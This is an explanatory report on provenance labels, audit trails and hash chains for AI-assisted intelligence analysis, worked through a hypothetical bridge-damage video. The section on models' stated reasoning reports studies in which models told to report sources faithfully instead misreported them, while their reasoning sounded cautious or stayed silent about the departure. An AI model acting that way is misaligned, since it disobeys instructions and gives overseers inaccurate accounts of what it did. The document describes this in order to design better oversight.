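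More checking is not always better. If a relief train waits three hours for a blind review, its food arrives three hours late, and people could die because of that too. If the officials can't wait, the analyst should tell them which checks are unfinished. Reviewers also get tired. If an agency makes them work through background notes all morning, they will pay less attention to the bridge in the afternoon. A review can also make a good draft worse. If 98 of 100 claims are right, and a reviewer fixes one of the two errors but wrongly changes three correct claims, 96 are right afterwards.

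When there are many targets, the hardest objection to answer is that the check takes too much time. If two people spent two hours each on every one of 1,000 targets, they would need 4,000 hours, or 500 eight-hour shifts. A commander without that much staff time can approve fewer targets, take longer, or accept a weaker check. The commander should make that choice openly before the first strike, because otherwise the reviewers will weaken the check themselves by spending less time on each target.

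## Labels that separate raw material from machine-processed material

A reviewer with only a few minutes should check the claims that nobody has checked yet. To find them, the reviewer needs provenance labels, which record where an item or claim came from and what people and machines have done to it. US intelligence agencies have long had detailed rules for stating where a claim came from, and since December 2024 they have also had rules for stating what a machine did to it.

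### The four devices in Directive 206

Intelligence Community Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), tells analysts how to describe their sources in finished reports. It gives them four devices:

| Device | What it does | In the bridge report |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | A numbered endnote for each source that the text cites or a judgment depends on | The channel's name, the post's identifier and the posting date |
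| Appended reference citation | An optional pointer to background that doesn't affect the analysis | A history of the railway line |
| Source descriptor | A short account of one source's quality | "New channel with no record on structural damage. The person who posted the video may not have filmed it." |
| Source summary statement | An account of all the sources together, including which matter most and which conflict | "The judgment about the trains rests mainly on one video and a newspaper report that a freight train crossed. We have no findings from engineers." |

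Under the directive, an endnote should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. For the bridge, that source is the post rather than a model's summary of it, so the directive already suggested treating model output as a secondary source.

Triage is harder to label. When a model rejects 9,500 posts, the report doesn't cite them, and the directive forbids adding citations only to show how wide a search was. The source summary statement is the natural place to say that a model chose the material, but the directive only encourages analysts to write one.

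The directive also has exceptions that affect labels. In a crisis, an agency can send out a report without full sourcing and reissue it within 30 days, by which time the decision about the relief train has already been made. Agencies remove all sourcing from public versions. The directive defines a disseminated product as one that an agency has "reviewed or validated", so it is unclear how the rules apply to a product made without human involvement.

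### What Standard 206-01 added for AI

ODNI can add rules for new kinds of source by issuing a standard under the directive. It did so on 2 December 2024 with Standard 206-01, which covers public information, commercial information and OSINT. The standard applies to reports that mix open and secret sources as well as to pure OSINT. It replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. The 2017 version did not mention AI, according to a Pangea Research commentary on the standard.

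Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's OSINT executive, called the standard "the first of several updates" in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*. As of July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* listed no revision.

For AI tools, the standard asks for more than a name. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a practitioner's checklist, lists the tool, its version and relevant parameters, the origin of its training data, and measures of its performance such as precision and recall. The standard names three kinds of AI, and different details matter for each. Applied to the bridge, the citations would need roughly this:

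| Kind of AI | What it did | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Passed 500 of 10,000 posts to the analyst | Version, cut-off score, training data, and precision and recall on similar posts |
| Computer vision | Marked possible damage on a satellite image | Version, the images it learned from, its accuracy, and the confidence level above which it reports damage |
| Generative AI | Summarised the post | Version, exact prompt, and any standing instructions the system adds to the prompt |

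For a purpose-built detector, the training data can be the most useful entry in the citation. It would have shown analysts that the model that failed in North Africa had relied on European data. For a commercial chatbot, the analyst may have to write "not disclosed". *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019) calls for future products to also state which data had the greatest impact on a prediction, but nobody can do this for an ordinary chatbot answer.

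If the label's performance figure is a developer's score on a public test, the officials still won't know how well the model translates captions in this dialect. "Wrong on 9 of 200 local captions, tested in March" is shorter and more informative.

One of the standard's own examples shows how little a label for generative AI can contain. Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces a sample source descriptor that names an invented platform and gives the prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A colleague could use this to try to repeat the request. But a descriptor is supposed to help a reader judge a source's quality, and this one doesn't show whether anyone opened the citations or found the report accurate. Other parts of the full citation could give the version and test results, but those wouldn't show whether anyone had checked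 this report either.

Pangea Research reads the standard as treating an AI tool as a source, with its training data as its "access". The comparison is risky because a model lacks the direct access to events that a human source may have. The safest form is one endnote that cites the post as the evidence and notes in the descriptor that a model translated or summarised it. If the model has its own endnote, a hurried reader may count two sources.

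### Data that another company has already processed

Machine processing may also happen before the material reaches the agency. NGA's Luno programme buys unclassified analysis from companies on subjects such as economic activity. At a conference in May 2026, Sandra Auchter, who runs NGA's commercial operations, said that 85 to 90 per cent of the Luno contracts awarded by then used some form of AI, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*.

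Pangea Research explains that, under Standard 206-01, when a data provider is not the original source, the citation should state who owns or created the original data, where it is hosted, and what anyone has added or changed. Suppose a vendor's risk feed shows an alert that reads "rail bridge damaged, confidence 0.8". If the analyst cites only the vendor, the alert appears to corroborate the video. If the citation includes the fact that the vendor's model produced the alert from posts on a messaging app, the analyst has a reason to check whether those posts contain the same 40-second video, which they could well do.

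If a vendor refuses to disclose where its material came from, the citation should record that the origin is unknown. Readers without a subscription can't check a paid source directly, so its description needs to be more detailed than the description of a public post.

### NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" template

NGA puts a label on the product itself, where a busy reader is more likely to see it than a citation at the end of a report. In June 2025 Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that every AI-generated product now carried a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Whitworth suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to do this routinely. The label was meant to let commanders, the defense secretary and the president assess the risk and ask further questions.

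The template includes a matrix that shows whether a machine did the "exploitation" (analysis) of the image or the dissemination. Software fills it in from information in the product. The distinction matters because nobody may have looked at the image if a detector marked a hole in the bridge and software sent out the alert, whereas a person has looked at it if an analyst marked the hole and software only sent out the result.

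Whitworth also described the labelled products as "100 percent machine-generated", which seems to conflict with a matrix that separates the two stages. NGA would not release a picture of the template or its full wording, so outsiders can't tell how a partly automated product looks to its readers or whether the label gives an error rate. NGA may have the figures to provide one for some models. Whitworth (2025) announced in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that the agency had accredited its first two GEOINT models and set criteria for a "model card", which usually records what a model is for and how it performed in tests. A label that linked to the card would let readers look up how far to trust the detector.

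News since then has been about NGA's broader plans for AI. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026) reports that Whitworth's successor, Michele Bredenkamp, promised a framework for the agency's use of AI and said that people would stay involved in the decisions that matter most. A senior NGA officer gave more detail in June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. Neither article mentions the template, so it isn't clear whether NGA has kept, changed or dropped it.

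Semafor and other accounts differ on whether people helped write the CIA's first AI-generated report, and a public matrix of this kind could also have settled that question.

### A set of labels for the bridge video

The labels proposed below are meant to track an item through every step from first capture to finished claim, which neither the directives nor NGA's template does. Each label records what happened, who or what did it, and how far a person has checked the result.

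| Stage | Label |
|---|---|
| Raw capture | V1. Video and post, saved from the public channel at 11:40 on 16 April. Unchanged since. Nobody has checked whether it is genuine. |
| Machine-translated | V1-T. English version of the caption in V1, by translation model A, version 2. No reader of the language has checked it. |
| Machine-selected | V1. Triage model B, version 5, chose this post from 10,000. An analyst read 300 of the 9,500 rejects and found none relevant. |
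| Machine-summarised | V1-S. Summary of V1-T by model C, version 4, prompt 12. Nobody has compared it with V1. |
| Location proposed by a model | V1-L. Model D, version 1, suggests the town's railway bridge. Unconfirmed. |
| Location confirmed by a person | V1-L. Analyst 1 matched V1 to satellite images. Analyst 2 repeated the match without seeing the first. Confirmed. Model D first suggested the place. |

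The label "raw" means only that an item has not been altered since the agency saved it. If somebody generated the bridge video with AI and posted it, the agency's unaltered copy would still be labeled raw. Pfaff (2026) writes in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that analysts must keep evaluating both how intelligence was produced and whether the information is accurate. A provenance label helps analysts evaluate how an item was produced, but it can only record their judgment of its accuracy.

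Translations and summaries get their own identifiers because they are new texts. An analyst who sees "V1-S" knows to go back to V1, and the separate identifiers prevent a system from overwriting the original caption with the English translation. Selection leaves the video unchanged, but it still needs a label because it affects what the analyst can say about the missing posts.

New entries should be added to a label without replacing the old ones. Suppose a linguist checks model A's translation against the original caption and changes "destroyed" to "hit". The new label reads "translated by model A, corrected by a linguist", because "translated by a linguist" would hide that the linguist may have seen the machine's version first. The confirmed location's label still names model D for the same reason. If the agency later discovers that model D suggests famous bridges too often, it can find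 every location that began as one of the model's suggestions.

Checking one step also does not verify the others. The two analysts who confirmed where the video was filmed have not read the caption, so its translation remains unchecked.

### Why claims need their own labels

The corrected bridge report could carry a label that says "drafted with a model, reviewed by an analyst". This would be true of every sentence in it and would help a reader with none of them, because the sentences came about in quite different ways:

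| Claim | What its label would say |
|---|---|
| The footpath has a hole | An analyst saw it in V1. Location confirmed. |
| The damage happened on 16 April | The caption says so. A linguist checked the translation. Nobody has confirmed the date. |
| There is a roughly even chance that relief trains can't cross | The analyst's judgment, based on V1, the newspaper report and an untested assumption about the track. |

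Directive 206 ties endnotes to particular claims, so agencies already have a place for these labels. The full label can go in the endnote. The sentence itself needs to show only what remains unchecked, as in the draft's "we have not confirmed the date".

Researchers have built software that follows claims in this way. *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (2020) uses a fictional exercise in which analysts conclude that a cargo ship, the Lady Ada, is in the United States. The screen shows three paths to that claim. One starts from the ship's own transponder signal, and the others from a shipping news article and a tweet that language software had processed. The system can trace what each claim depends on, so an analyst can check what remains if a source turns out to be wrong. If someone discredits the tweet, for example, the analyst can see that the transponder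 signal still supports the conclusion, which a single label on the whole report could not show.

It also follows that a claim should carry a label for every machine step behind it until a person has checked that step against its input. If a model summarises a machine translation and an editor only tidies the summary's English, the claim stays labelled "machine-translated, machine-summarised", because the editor has checked neither step. Without this rule, each rewrite by a person would make the material look less processed than it is.

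Labeling software can only use what it has recorded. If an analyst pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot open in another window, an automatic label may credit the paragraph to the analyst. A model's own citations are also weaker evidence than they look. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes these citations, which are part of the model's output, from a platform's log of the documents it retrieved and passed to the model. None of the four vendors covered offers cryptographic proof of where the retrieved documents came from. A label such as "based on V1 and the railway notice" should therefore come from the log rather than the model's citations, and a person still has to compare the claim with both sources.

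### Labels that get lost

Somebody copies a sentence about the bridge from the report into a slide for a meeting, without the endnote or the page template. By the afternoon, officials are discussing "the destroyed bridge", and nobody in the room knows that the phrase came from an unchecked translation.

The simplest way to protect a label is to put its most important part in the sentence. In "According to a machine translation of the caption, the bridge was destroyed," the label survives copying, unlike a superscript number. Under a similar rule in Directive 206, the descriptor should appear in the text when the text cites a source directly.

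Labels for images and video can be stored inside the file. The best-known method is the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. *AI Identity* (2026) describes its central part, the manifest, as a signed record embedded in the file. It lists the AI model that made or changed the content, what went into the content, and any later edits. OpenAI, for example, puts these records in images from its DALL·E 3 model.

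In simplified form, signing the bridge video would work like this:

1. The phone's software calculates a hash of the video, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed a single frame.
2. It writes the hash into the manifest, along with statements such as the time and the device.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds.
4. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check the signature, recalculate the hash and compare the two codes.

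If both checks succeed, the analyst knows that the holder of that key signed these statements about this video and that nobody has altered the statements or the video since. If somebody later edits the video to add a hole to the track, the hash will no longer match.

A manifest with a valid signature can still be false or misleading. A person could play a faked video on a good screen and film it with a phone that signs its recordings. The signature would be valid, and the manifest would correctly record that a camera made the file that morning. A phone can also have the wrong time or receive a false location signal. The list of edits includes only those made with software that adds to the list. An analyst also has to decide whether to trust the signer, since a hostile state's news agency can sign its videos too.

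A missing credential proves very little. Many genuine videos never had one, and a screenshot or re-encoded copy can lose it. The bridge video came through a messaging app, so the analyst should expect to find no credential and carry on with the usual checks. If the person who filmed it can supply the original with an intact credential, that would add to the shadow's evidence of when the video was recorded, but it would not show whether a train can cross the bridge.

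### Labels that appear on everything

A label is useful only if some items don't have it. Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said at the June 2026 event covered by MeriTalk that analysts start work on an image by running computer vision on it. If "AI-assisted" covers any use of AI, the label will soon be on nearly every NGA product and won't help readers decide which ones to check more closely.

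Advertisers have run into the same problem. MarTech's *IAB launches AI transparency and disclosure framework* reports that their trade body, the IAB, asks for a label only where AI meaningfully changes what people think they are seeing. The IAB exempts routine editing to avoid "disclosure overload".

An intelligence agency could adopt a similar threshold and show a label when a machine step could have changed what a claim says, where it places an event, or which evidence the analyst saw. Translation, summary, triage and a proposed location would qualify, but spell-checking would not. Somebody has to decide which steps are important, and an analyst in a hurry has a reason to decide that a step isn't. It is better for the software to record every step and use a fixed rule to choose which ones to show the reader. A reviewer can then open the full list if something looks odd.

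### "Human-reviewed" after a glance

The label saying that a person has checked the material is the most tempting to misuse, because human review can exempt publishers from having to label AI-generated text in the EU. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who publishes such text to inform people on matters of public interest must label it unless it has had human review or editorial control, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. The duty applies from 2 August 2026, although the code of practice is voluntary, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content*.

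A publisher can therefore avoid the label by having someone review the text, which creates an incentive to give it only a quick look. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives an example of text that would need a label without "substantive human editorial review". People tend to count too little reading as substantive, especially late in the working day.

Intelligence labels should work the other way round. Human review adds a line and never removes the machine's. The line should also say what the reviewer did, because "human-reviewed" could describe any of these:

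| What the reviewer did | What the label should say |
|---|---|
| Read the draft and found it plausible | "Read by analyst 2. Sources not opened." |
| Opened the cited passage for each claim | "Analyst 2 compared all eight claims with their sources." |
| Worked from the original items without seeing the draft | "Analyst 2 reached the same judgment independently." |

The reviewer in the first row did useful work, and the label describes it without overstating it. People are also less likely to sign "compared all eight claims with their sources" after a glance than to click a button marked "reviewed", though some still will. The planted errors used to measure how well reviewers check can also show whether the claims they sign as compared contain fewer mistakes than the ones they only read.

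### What readers do with a label

NGA uses its template in the hope that a president or commander who sees "machine-generated" will ask better questions. The reader could also ignore the label or distrust a good product because of it.

In the aircraft experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people who knew different amounts about AI differed in how readily they followed advice with an AI label. The same label can therefore affect two officials differently. But the participants were members of the public judging pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how an official would respond to a label on a finished report.

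Ellison, in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that analysts urgently need basic training in AI to become confident users of its output. The argument applies at least as much to the officials who read the finished reports, since "recall 81 per cent" doesn't help someone who doesn't know what recall is. Analysts could instead write that the model may have missed about one relevant post in five.

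An agency that wants to know whether its labels work has to measure how they affect right and wrong claims separately. Suppose 1,000 claims include 50 wrong ones, and that readers with no label to guide them accept 90 per cent of the right claims and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. A general "AI-generated" label makes them more suspicious of everything and lowers both rates by 20 points. A specific label marks only the 100 claims that nobody has traced to a source, which include 40 of the wrong ones, and readers hold those back until someone has checked them:

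| Label | Right claims accepted, out of 950 | Wrong claims accepted, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 855 | 30 |
| "AI-generated" on everything | 665 | 20 |
| "Not traced to a source" on 100 claims | 801 | 6 |

These numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison. The general label stops 10 errors but also blocks 190 correct claims. The specific label stops 24 errors and blocks 54 correct claims, which can be restored once somebody has checked them. This advantage depends on most errors being among the claims that nobody has traced, which is likely if people trace claims properly and unlikely if they sign for checks they haven't made.

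An agency could run this as an experiment with its own readers, using old reports whose errors it knows. Each official would see the same claims with one of the three labels, chosen at random, and say which claims they would act on.

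## Keeping an audit trail for an assessment

A provenance label sums up a check in a line or two, but someone will eventually want the details. Suppose that fourteen months after the relief train, an inspector asks why officials heard there was "a roughly even chance" that it couldn't cross the bridge. By then the analyst has changed jobs, the channel has deleted the video, and the agency has stopped using the model that translated the caption, so the inspector can work only from what the agency stored.

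That stored record is the audit trail, and it has to let a stranger see each item as it was when captured, what each model received and returned, what people changed and why, and who approved the report. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version of the model was running, which prompt template it used and who approved its release. In many organisations those details are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads, which makes them hard to put in order.

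### What each entry should contain

The entry for one step, the machine summary of the bridge post, could look like this:

| Field | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Item | V1-T, the English version of the caption in V1 |
| Capture time | V1 saved at 11:40 on 16 April |
| File hash | A code for each stored file, which shows later whether anyone has altered it |
| Model and version | Model C, version 4, and its settings |
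| Prompt | The full text of prompt 12 and the system's standing instructions |
| Retrieved material | Nineteen reposts of the video, saved as the model received them |
| Output | "Multiple local sources report the destruction of the bridge" |
| Edits | Analyst 1 changed "multiple local sources" to "one channel" because every post copied V1, and "destruction" to "damage" because the video shows only a hole in the footpath |
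| Reviewer | Analyst 2 compared the edited sentence with V1 at 15:10 |
| Decision | The team leader approved the sentence for the report at 15:40 |

Software can fill in most of the audit trail, but only people can supply the reason for an edit, and a busy analyst will be tempted to leave it blank. Without the reason, the inspector would see that "multiple local sources" became "one channel" but couldn't tell whether the analyst had traced the reposts or just preferred a cautious phrase.

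The record of an approval should also include what the approver saw, as well as their name. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, stores the approval request that the person saw. An approval means less if the team leader saw a finished paragraph and no sources. When one agent hands work to another, the log entries also name the agent that made the request. *KYA* (2026), a similar design, keeps the exact text of any database query an agent tried to run, which would help someone work out why a search missed the photo of the cracked pier.

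An audit trail is much easier to search when it is stored in separate fields than in a long text file. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched structured logs for safety-rule decisions and for delegated tasks, every result was relevant. In a plain text search of the same material, about one result in 77 was relevant for safety-rule decisions and one in 13 for delegated tasks. The workloads were artificial, so the gap could be different in a real agency.

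Deciding how much rejected material to keep from a search or triage model is harder. The UN human rights office's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* tells investigators to record the search terms that led to relevant material, and the name and version of any automated tool. It calls recording every search result "unduly burdensome", which is sensible for a person typing into a search engine. But if a triage model scores 10,000 posts and rejects 9,500, software can save the full list and its scores with almost no effort, and without that list nobody can later draw a sample from the rejects.

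Entries also have to connect. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), from the body that sets standards for the web, provides a vocabulary for this with three basic types:

- An entity is a thing, such as the video, the caption or the summary.
- An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities, as translation does.
- An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for what happened.

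In these terms, the translation used the caption in V1 and generated V1-T. Model A did the translation on behalf of analyst 1, who keeps some responsibility for the result. Software can follow such links from a sentence in the report back to the video, even across systems from different companies.

The log shows only what could have influenced a sentence the model wrote. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, a model that received four items may have based a sentence on only one of them.

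### How a hash chain exposes changes

The hashes in an audit trail work like the one in a signed video. Each is a fixed-length code calculated from a file. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The inspector can recalculate the code from the stored video and compare it with the one from 11:40 on 16 April.

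Comparing hashes shows only whether two files are identical. Messaging apps often compress videos, so a copy of the bridge video from another channel would probably have a different hash even if it looked the same.

Hashing each file doesn't protect the log, because someone could replace a file and its code together. A hash chain makes this harder. The hash of each entry covers the new record and the hash of the entry before it:

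hash of entry *n* = H(record *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

The idea is old, and *KYA* traces it to work by the cryptographers Bellare and Yee in 1997. Here are three entries for the bridge video, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Record | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11:40. Analyst 1 saved V1. | 0000 | 7d02 |
| 2 | 11:52. Model A, version 2, translated the caption as "bridge destroyed this morning". | 7d02 | b81e |
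| 3 | 14:05. A linguist changed "destroyed" to "hit". | b81e | 46af |

Suppose that months later someone tries to hide the mistranslation by changing entry 2 to "bridge hit this morning". Software that rechecks the log calculates a hash of 0c93 for that entry, which doesn't match the recorded hash, b81e. If the person replaces b81e with 0c93, entry 3 no longer matches, because it still lists b81e as the previous hash. Correcting entry 3 changes its own hash from 46af to d270, so the person has to alter every later entry as well.

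Someone who controls the whole log can do that and leave a chain with no breaks. Deleting the last few entries also leaves no breaks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) explains that a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with a hash stored somewhere else. If the inspector's office had received "46af" by email that evening, it could see that the third entry now has a different hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish such hashes on a public blockchain, for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on whom to trust. For audits inside one organisation, they consider a hash chain sufficient if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite.

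The hash chain protects an entry whether or not it is true. If the analyst's computer clock was an hour slow when the log recorded 10:40, the chain preserves the wrong time. It also preserves a reviewer's statement that they compared eight claims with their sources when they had checked only three. Planted errors can help catch that reviewer.

The links between entries don't reveal omissions either. If an analyst asks a chatbot in another window and types its answer into the draft, the recorded entries still link perfectly. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder does not guarantee completeness. An agency can reduce omissions by routing all its models through one system that logs automatically. It can also pick sentences from finished reports, look for the entries behind them, and require an explanation for any sentence without one.

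### Why a rerun can't replace the record

An audit trail needs more than the stored prompt, because running the model again may produce a different output, even with the temperature (the setting that controls how random its word choices are) at zero. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different completions. Servers process requests in batches, and the batching can slightly change the calculations. Special software made all 1,000 completions identical, but such measures cut how much work a server can do by about a third, and hosted services don't guarantee identical results.

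In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent for a small Llama model. Both models are old, and most of the outputs shared nearly all their words. In the assessment of the bridge, though, a one-word change could turn "hit" into "destroyed".

The model may also change. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies change the systems behind their commercial models without announcing it, and advises researchers to archive the raw outputs. Companies also withdraw models. The model that won Bellingcat's June 2025 geolocation test was gone from OpenAI's menu by August. An agency that runs an open model on its own machines can keep using it, but may still get different answers from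 identical settings.

Finally, the model may have used a version of a page that no longer exists. If the newspaper corrects its freight train article that evening, a rerun the next day will use a different text. The agency therefore has to store the model's output and copies of the pages it retrieved.

An inspector can still rerun the model to test whether its translation of the caption is stable. If 20 runs give "destroyed" 12 times and "hit" 8 times, the translation is unstable, and the inspector needs the stored output to know which version the analyst read.

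### A model's stated reasoning

Recent experiments suggest that the reasoning many models write out before they answer isn't a reliable explanation for a judgment, though an agency might want to file it as one.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual steps in a model's reasoning mattered in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They stopped a model after each step, let it finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps looked like the same routine self-check, but one made no difference while the other found a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. The experiment used small models on mathematics problems, so the result may not fully apply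 to large models and intelligence questions.

Models differ in how much their answers depend on the reasoning they write out. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models by removing reasoning steps one at a time, and found that most general-purpose models usually gave the same answer. OpenAI's o4-mini, which the company had trained specifically to reason, generally relied on its steps much more. Between 74 and 88 per cent of them were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent were on medical questions.

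A model's reasoning can sound responsible while the model ignores its instructions, which is a more serious problem for intelligence work. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models that had been told to report sources faithfully. On one set of sources, a Claude Sonnet model argued in 65 per cent of its reasoning that the source was misinformation, and then misreported it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning that it was departing from the source. An analyst studying a hostile government's claims needs them reported as they were made, including the false parts. Someone who read only Claude's reasoning might approve of its caution, so the log has to keep the original instruction beside the reasoning.

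Bindschaedler and colleagues leave model reasoning out of their log. They note that its form varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy concerns, and that some providers may forbid customers to log it. Where a provider allows it, the text is still worth keeping because it can help an investigator decide where to look. It should carry the same label as any other model output. The explanation for "a roughly even chance" has to come from the analyst, in a note written at the time.

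### What the rules require

*ODNI Releases Intelligence Community Standard for OSINT Discipline* (2025) made Standard 206-01 public in March 2025. According to Pangea Research, the standard requires an agency to preserve a record of a source for at least one year after issuing a report if the source changes rapidly and helped shape the report's conclusions. The bridge post qualifies because the channel could delete it at any moment.

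A one-year minimum is short, because an agency could follow the rule and still delete its copy of the video before an inspector arrives at fourteen months. Records can still matter years later. The analyst's note about changes at the school site in Minab was from 2019, about seven years before the strike. Agencies should keep the record for longer when a report supported a decision that led to deaths or could have. An agency could also reasonably apply the one-year minimum to model output, because the standard treats an AI tool as a source and the tool's output can change from one run to the next.

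The Berkeley Protocol is much more detailed for material that may end up in court. At a minimum, investigators capture the web address, the page's source code and a full-page image with the date and time. Ideally they also save the embedded video, any metadata and relevant comments, and record who collected the item and from which machine. They calculate a hash when they collect the item.

Investigators then keep an original that nobody edits and work on copies. For the bridge, an analyst who brightens a frame to see the track uses a working copy and notes the change. The chain of custody lists, in order, everyone who held the item, when it changed hands and what they did with it. OHCHR also cites expert advice to keep three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. It suggests regularly rechecking the hashes of random files because storage decays. If somebody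 deletes part of a collection, the log should record what they deleted, when and why.

This would be excessive for every background note, and the protocol accepts a screenshot or PDF for material that only supports internal work. But an agency can't always tell in advance which notes will matter. Saving the full page automatically takes little effort and avoids having to guess.

US rules on AI are broader and less specific. According to an unofficial summary by PolicyRisk, a US statute gave the Director of National Intelligence until 22 December 2024 to set AI policies, including minimum standards for audit documentation. Directive 505, which the Director signed in January 2025, requires agencies to audit their AI periodically and enter each model in a central registry. ODNI also wants data to be traceable from a model's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". When an expected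 change to an AI system could seriously disrupt another agency's work, agencies must give at least 30 days' notice, which would leave time to run the old and new versions on the same difficult captions.

The directive doesn't specify what a log of a single use must contain or how long an agency must keep it, so one agency could comply by storing every prompt and another by storing only the model's name.

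### The edit to ISW's map

An incident at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) shows how much one missing entry in an audit trail can matter. In November 2025, users of the betting site Polymarket had put $1.3 million into a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. ISW's interactive map decided the result. Under the rule in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, red shading on any part of one intersection by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time counted as capture.

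Someone edited the map to show a Russian advance over the intersection while Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town. The market paid out, with returns of up to 33,000 per cent, and the advance then disappeared from the map.

On 17 November ISW called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised. In its statement, ISW said someone had made the edit on the night of 15–16 November. It said it had removed the edit before the next day's work began and had not used it in any assessment. The statement did not say who made the edit, why, or how ISW found it. NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) reports that gamblers had complained publicly and that 404 Media covered the story on 1 December. ISW told 404 Media that it strongly disapproved of people using its maps to settle bets.

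Responsible Statecraft reports that on 18 November ISW removed a researcher's name from its map credits and website. An unnamed source said ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW did not confirm this. None of this establishes who made the edit or whether they had placed a bet.

Even the time of the edit is unclear. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* says the map showed the capture just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November. That was 5:48 a.m. in Washington, about half a day before the night ISW gives for the edit.

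A good log would settle the time and much else. It would need to show:

- the account and computer that made the edit, and the time in UTC
- the boundary of the Russian-held area before and after
- the evidence for the change, such as a geolocated video
- who approved it, or that nobody did
- who reversed it, when, and when each version appeared on the public map

The log would have to be kept where the people who edit the map couldn't alter it, with its latest hash stored elsewhere. Even then, the log wouldn't have prevented the edit, but software could have by requiring a second person to approve each change before publication.

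ISW's remedy is to add notes that mark map changes as provisional or final, but it relies on the team to update them. Someone who secretly altered the map overnight would have no reason to update the notes, so a false advance could appear on a map marked "finalized". The notes would be more reliable if the mapping software updated them automatically after every edit.

### Whether the record should replace the report

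The Cipher Brief essay that regretted the "lost layer of metadata" makes the more radical proposal that the main product of intelligence should be the full record of how analysts reached their judgments, rather than a finished report. Officials could question this record through a chat system at any time, and analysts would update it continuously. The essayists build intelligence programmes, so they have a stake in the idea, but they make a good case for it.

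The strongest part of that case is that an agency can later compare analysts' judgments with what happened, if they save each one as they make it and never revise it. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The bridge report put the chance that relief trains couldn't cross at about 50 per cent. If the trains crossed, the score is (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. A forecast of 80 per cent would have scored 0.64, and 20 per cent would have scored 0.04. One forecast proves little, but several hundred would show whose estimates to trust. The record could also show whether an error came from the translation, the choice of sources or the final inference. The essayists claim only that such a record makes accuracy measurable, not that it makes analysts more accurate.

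Secrecy is a serious obstacle to keeping a full audit trail. Under Directive 505, officials should consider classification by compilation, meaning that harmless items can become secret when combined. A single public post about the bridge reveals nothing sensitive, but an adversary who obtained a log of every search, prompt and rejected hypothesis would learn what the agency wanted to know and what it didn't know. If a model might reproduce secret data it has processed, its output normally takes the strictest marking on any of that data. The full record would therefore often be too secret for some of the officials who now receive the report, and a breach would do more damage.

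The record would also hold posts by thousands of people unconnected to the bridge. Under the Berkeley Protocol, investigators should avoid collecting more than they need. *aiAuthZ* partly addresses this problem by erasing the encrypted content of old entries but keeping their hashes, so the chain stays intact while the personal data becomes unrecoverable. An inspector can then confirm that the agency made a decision but can't read the post it relied on. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each entry its own key, so an agency can open three entries out of a thousand for an auditor and keep the others closed. This protection fails if a court compels the agency to hand over the key from which it derives the others.

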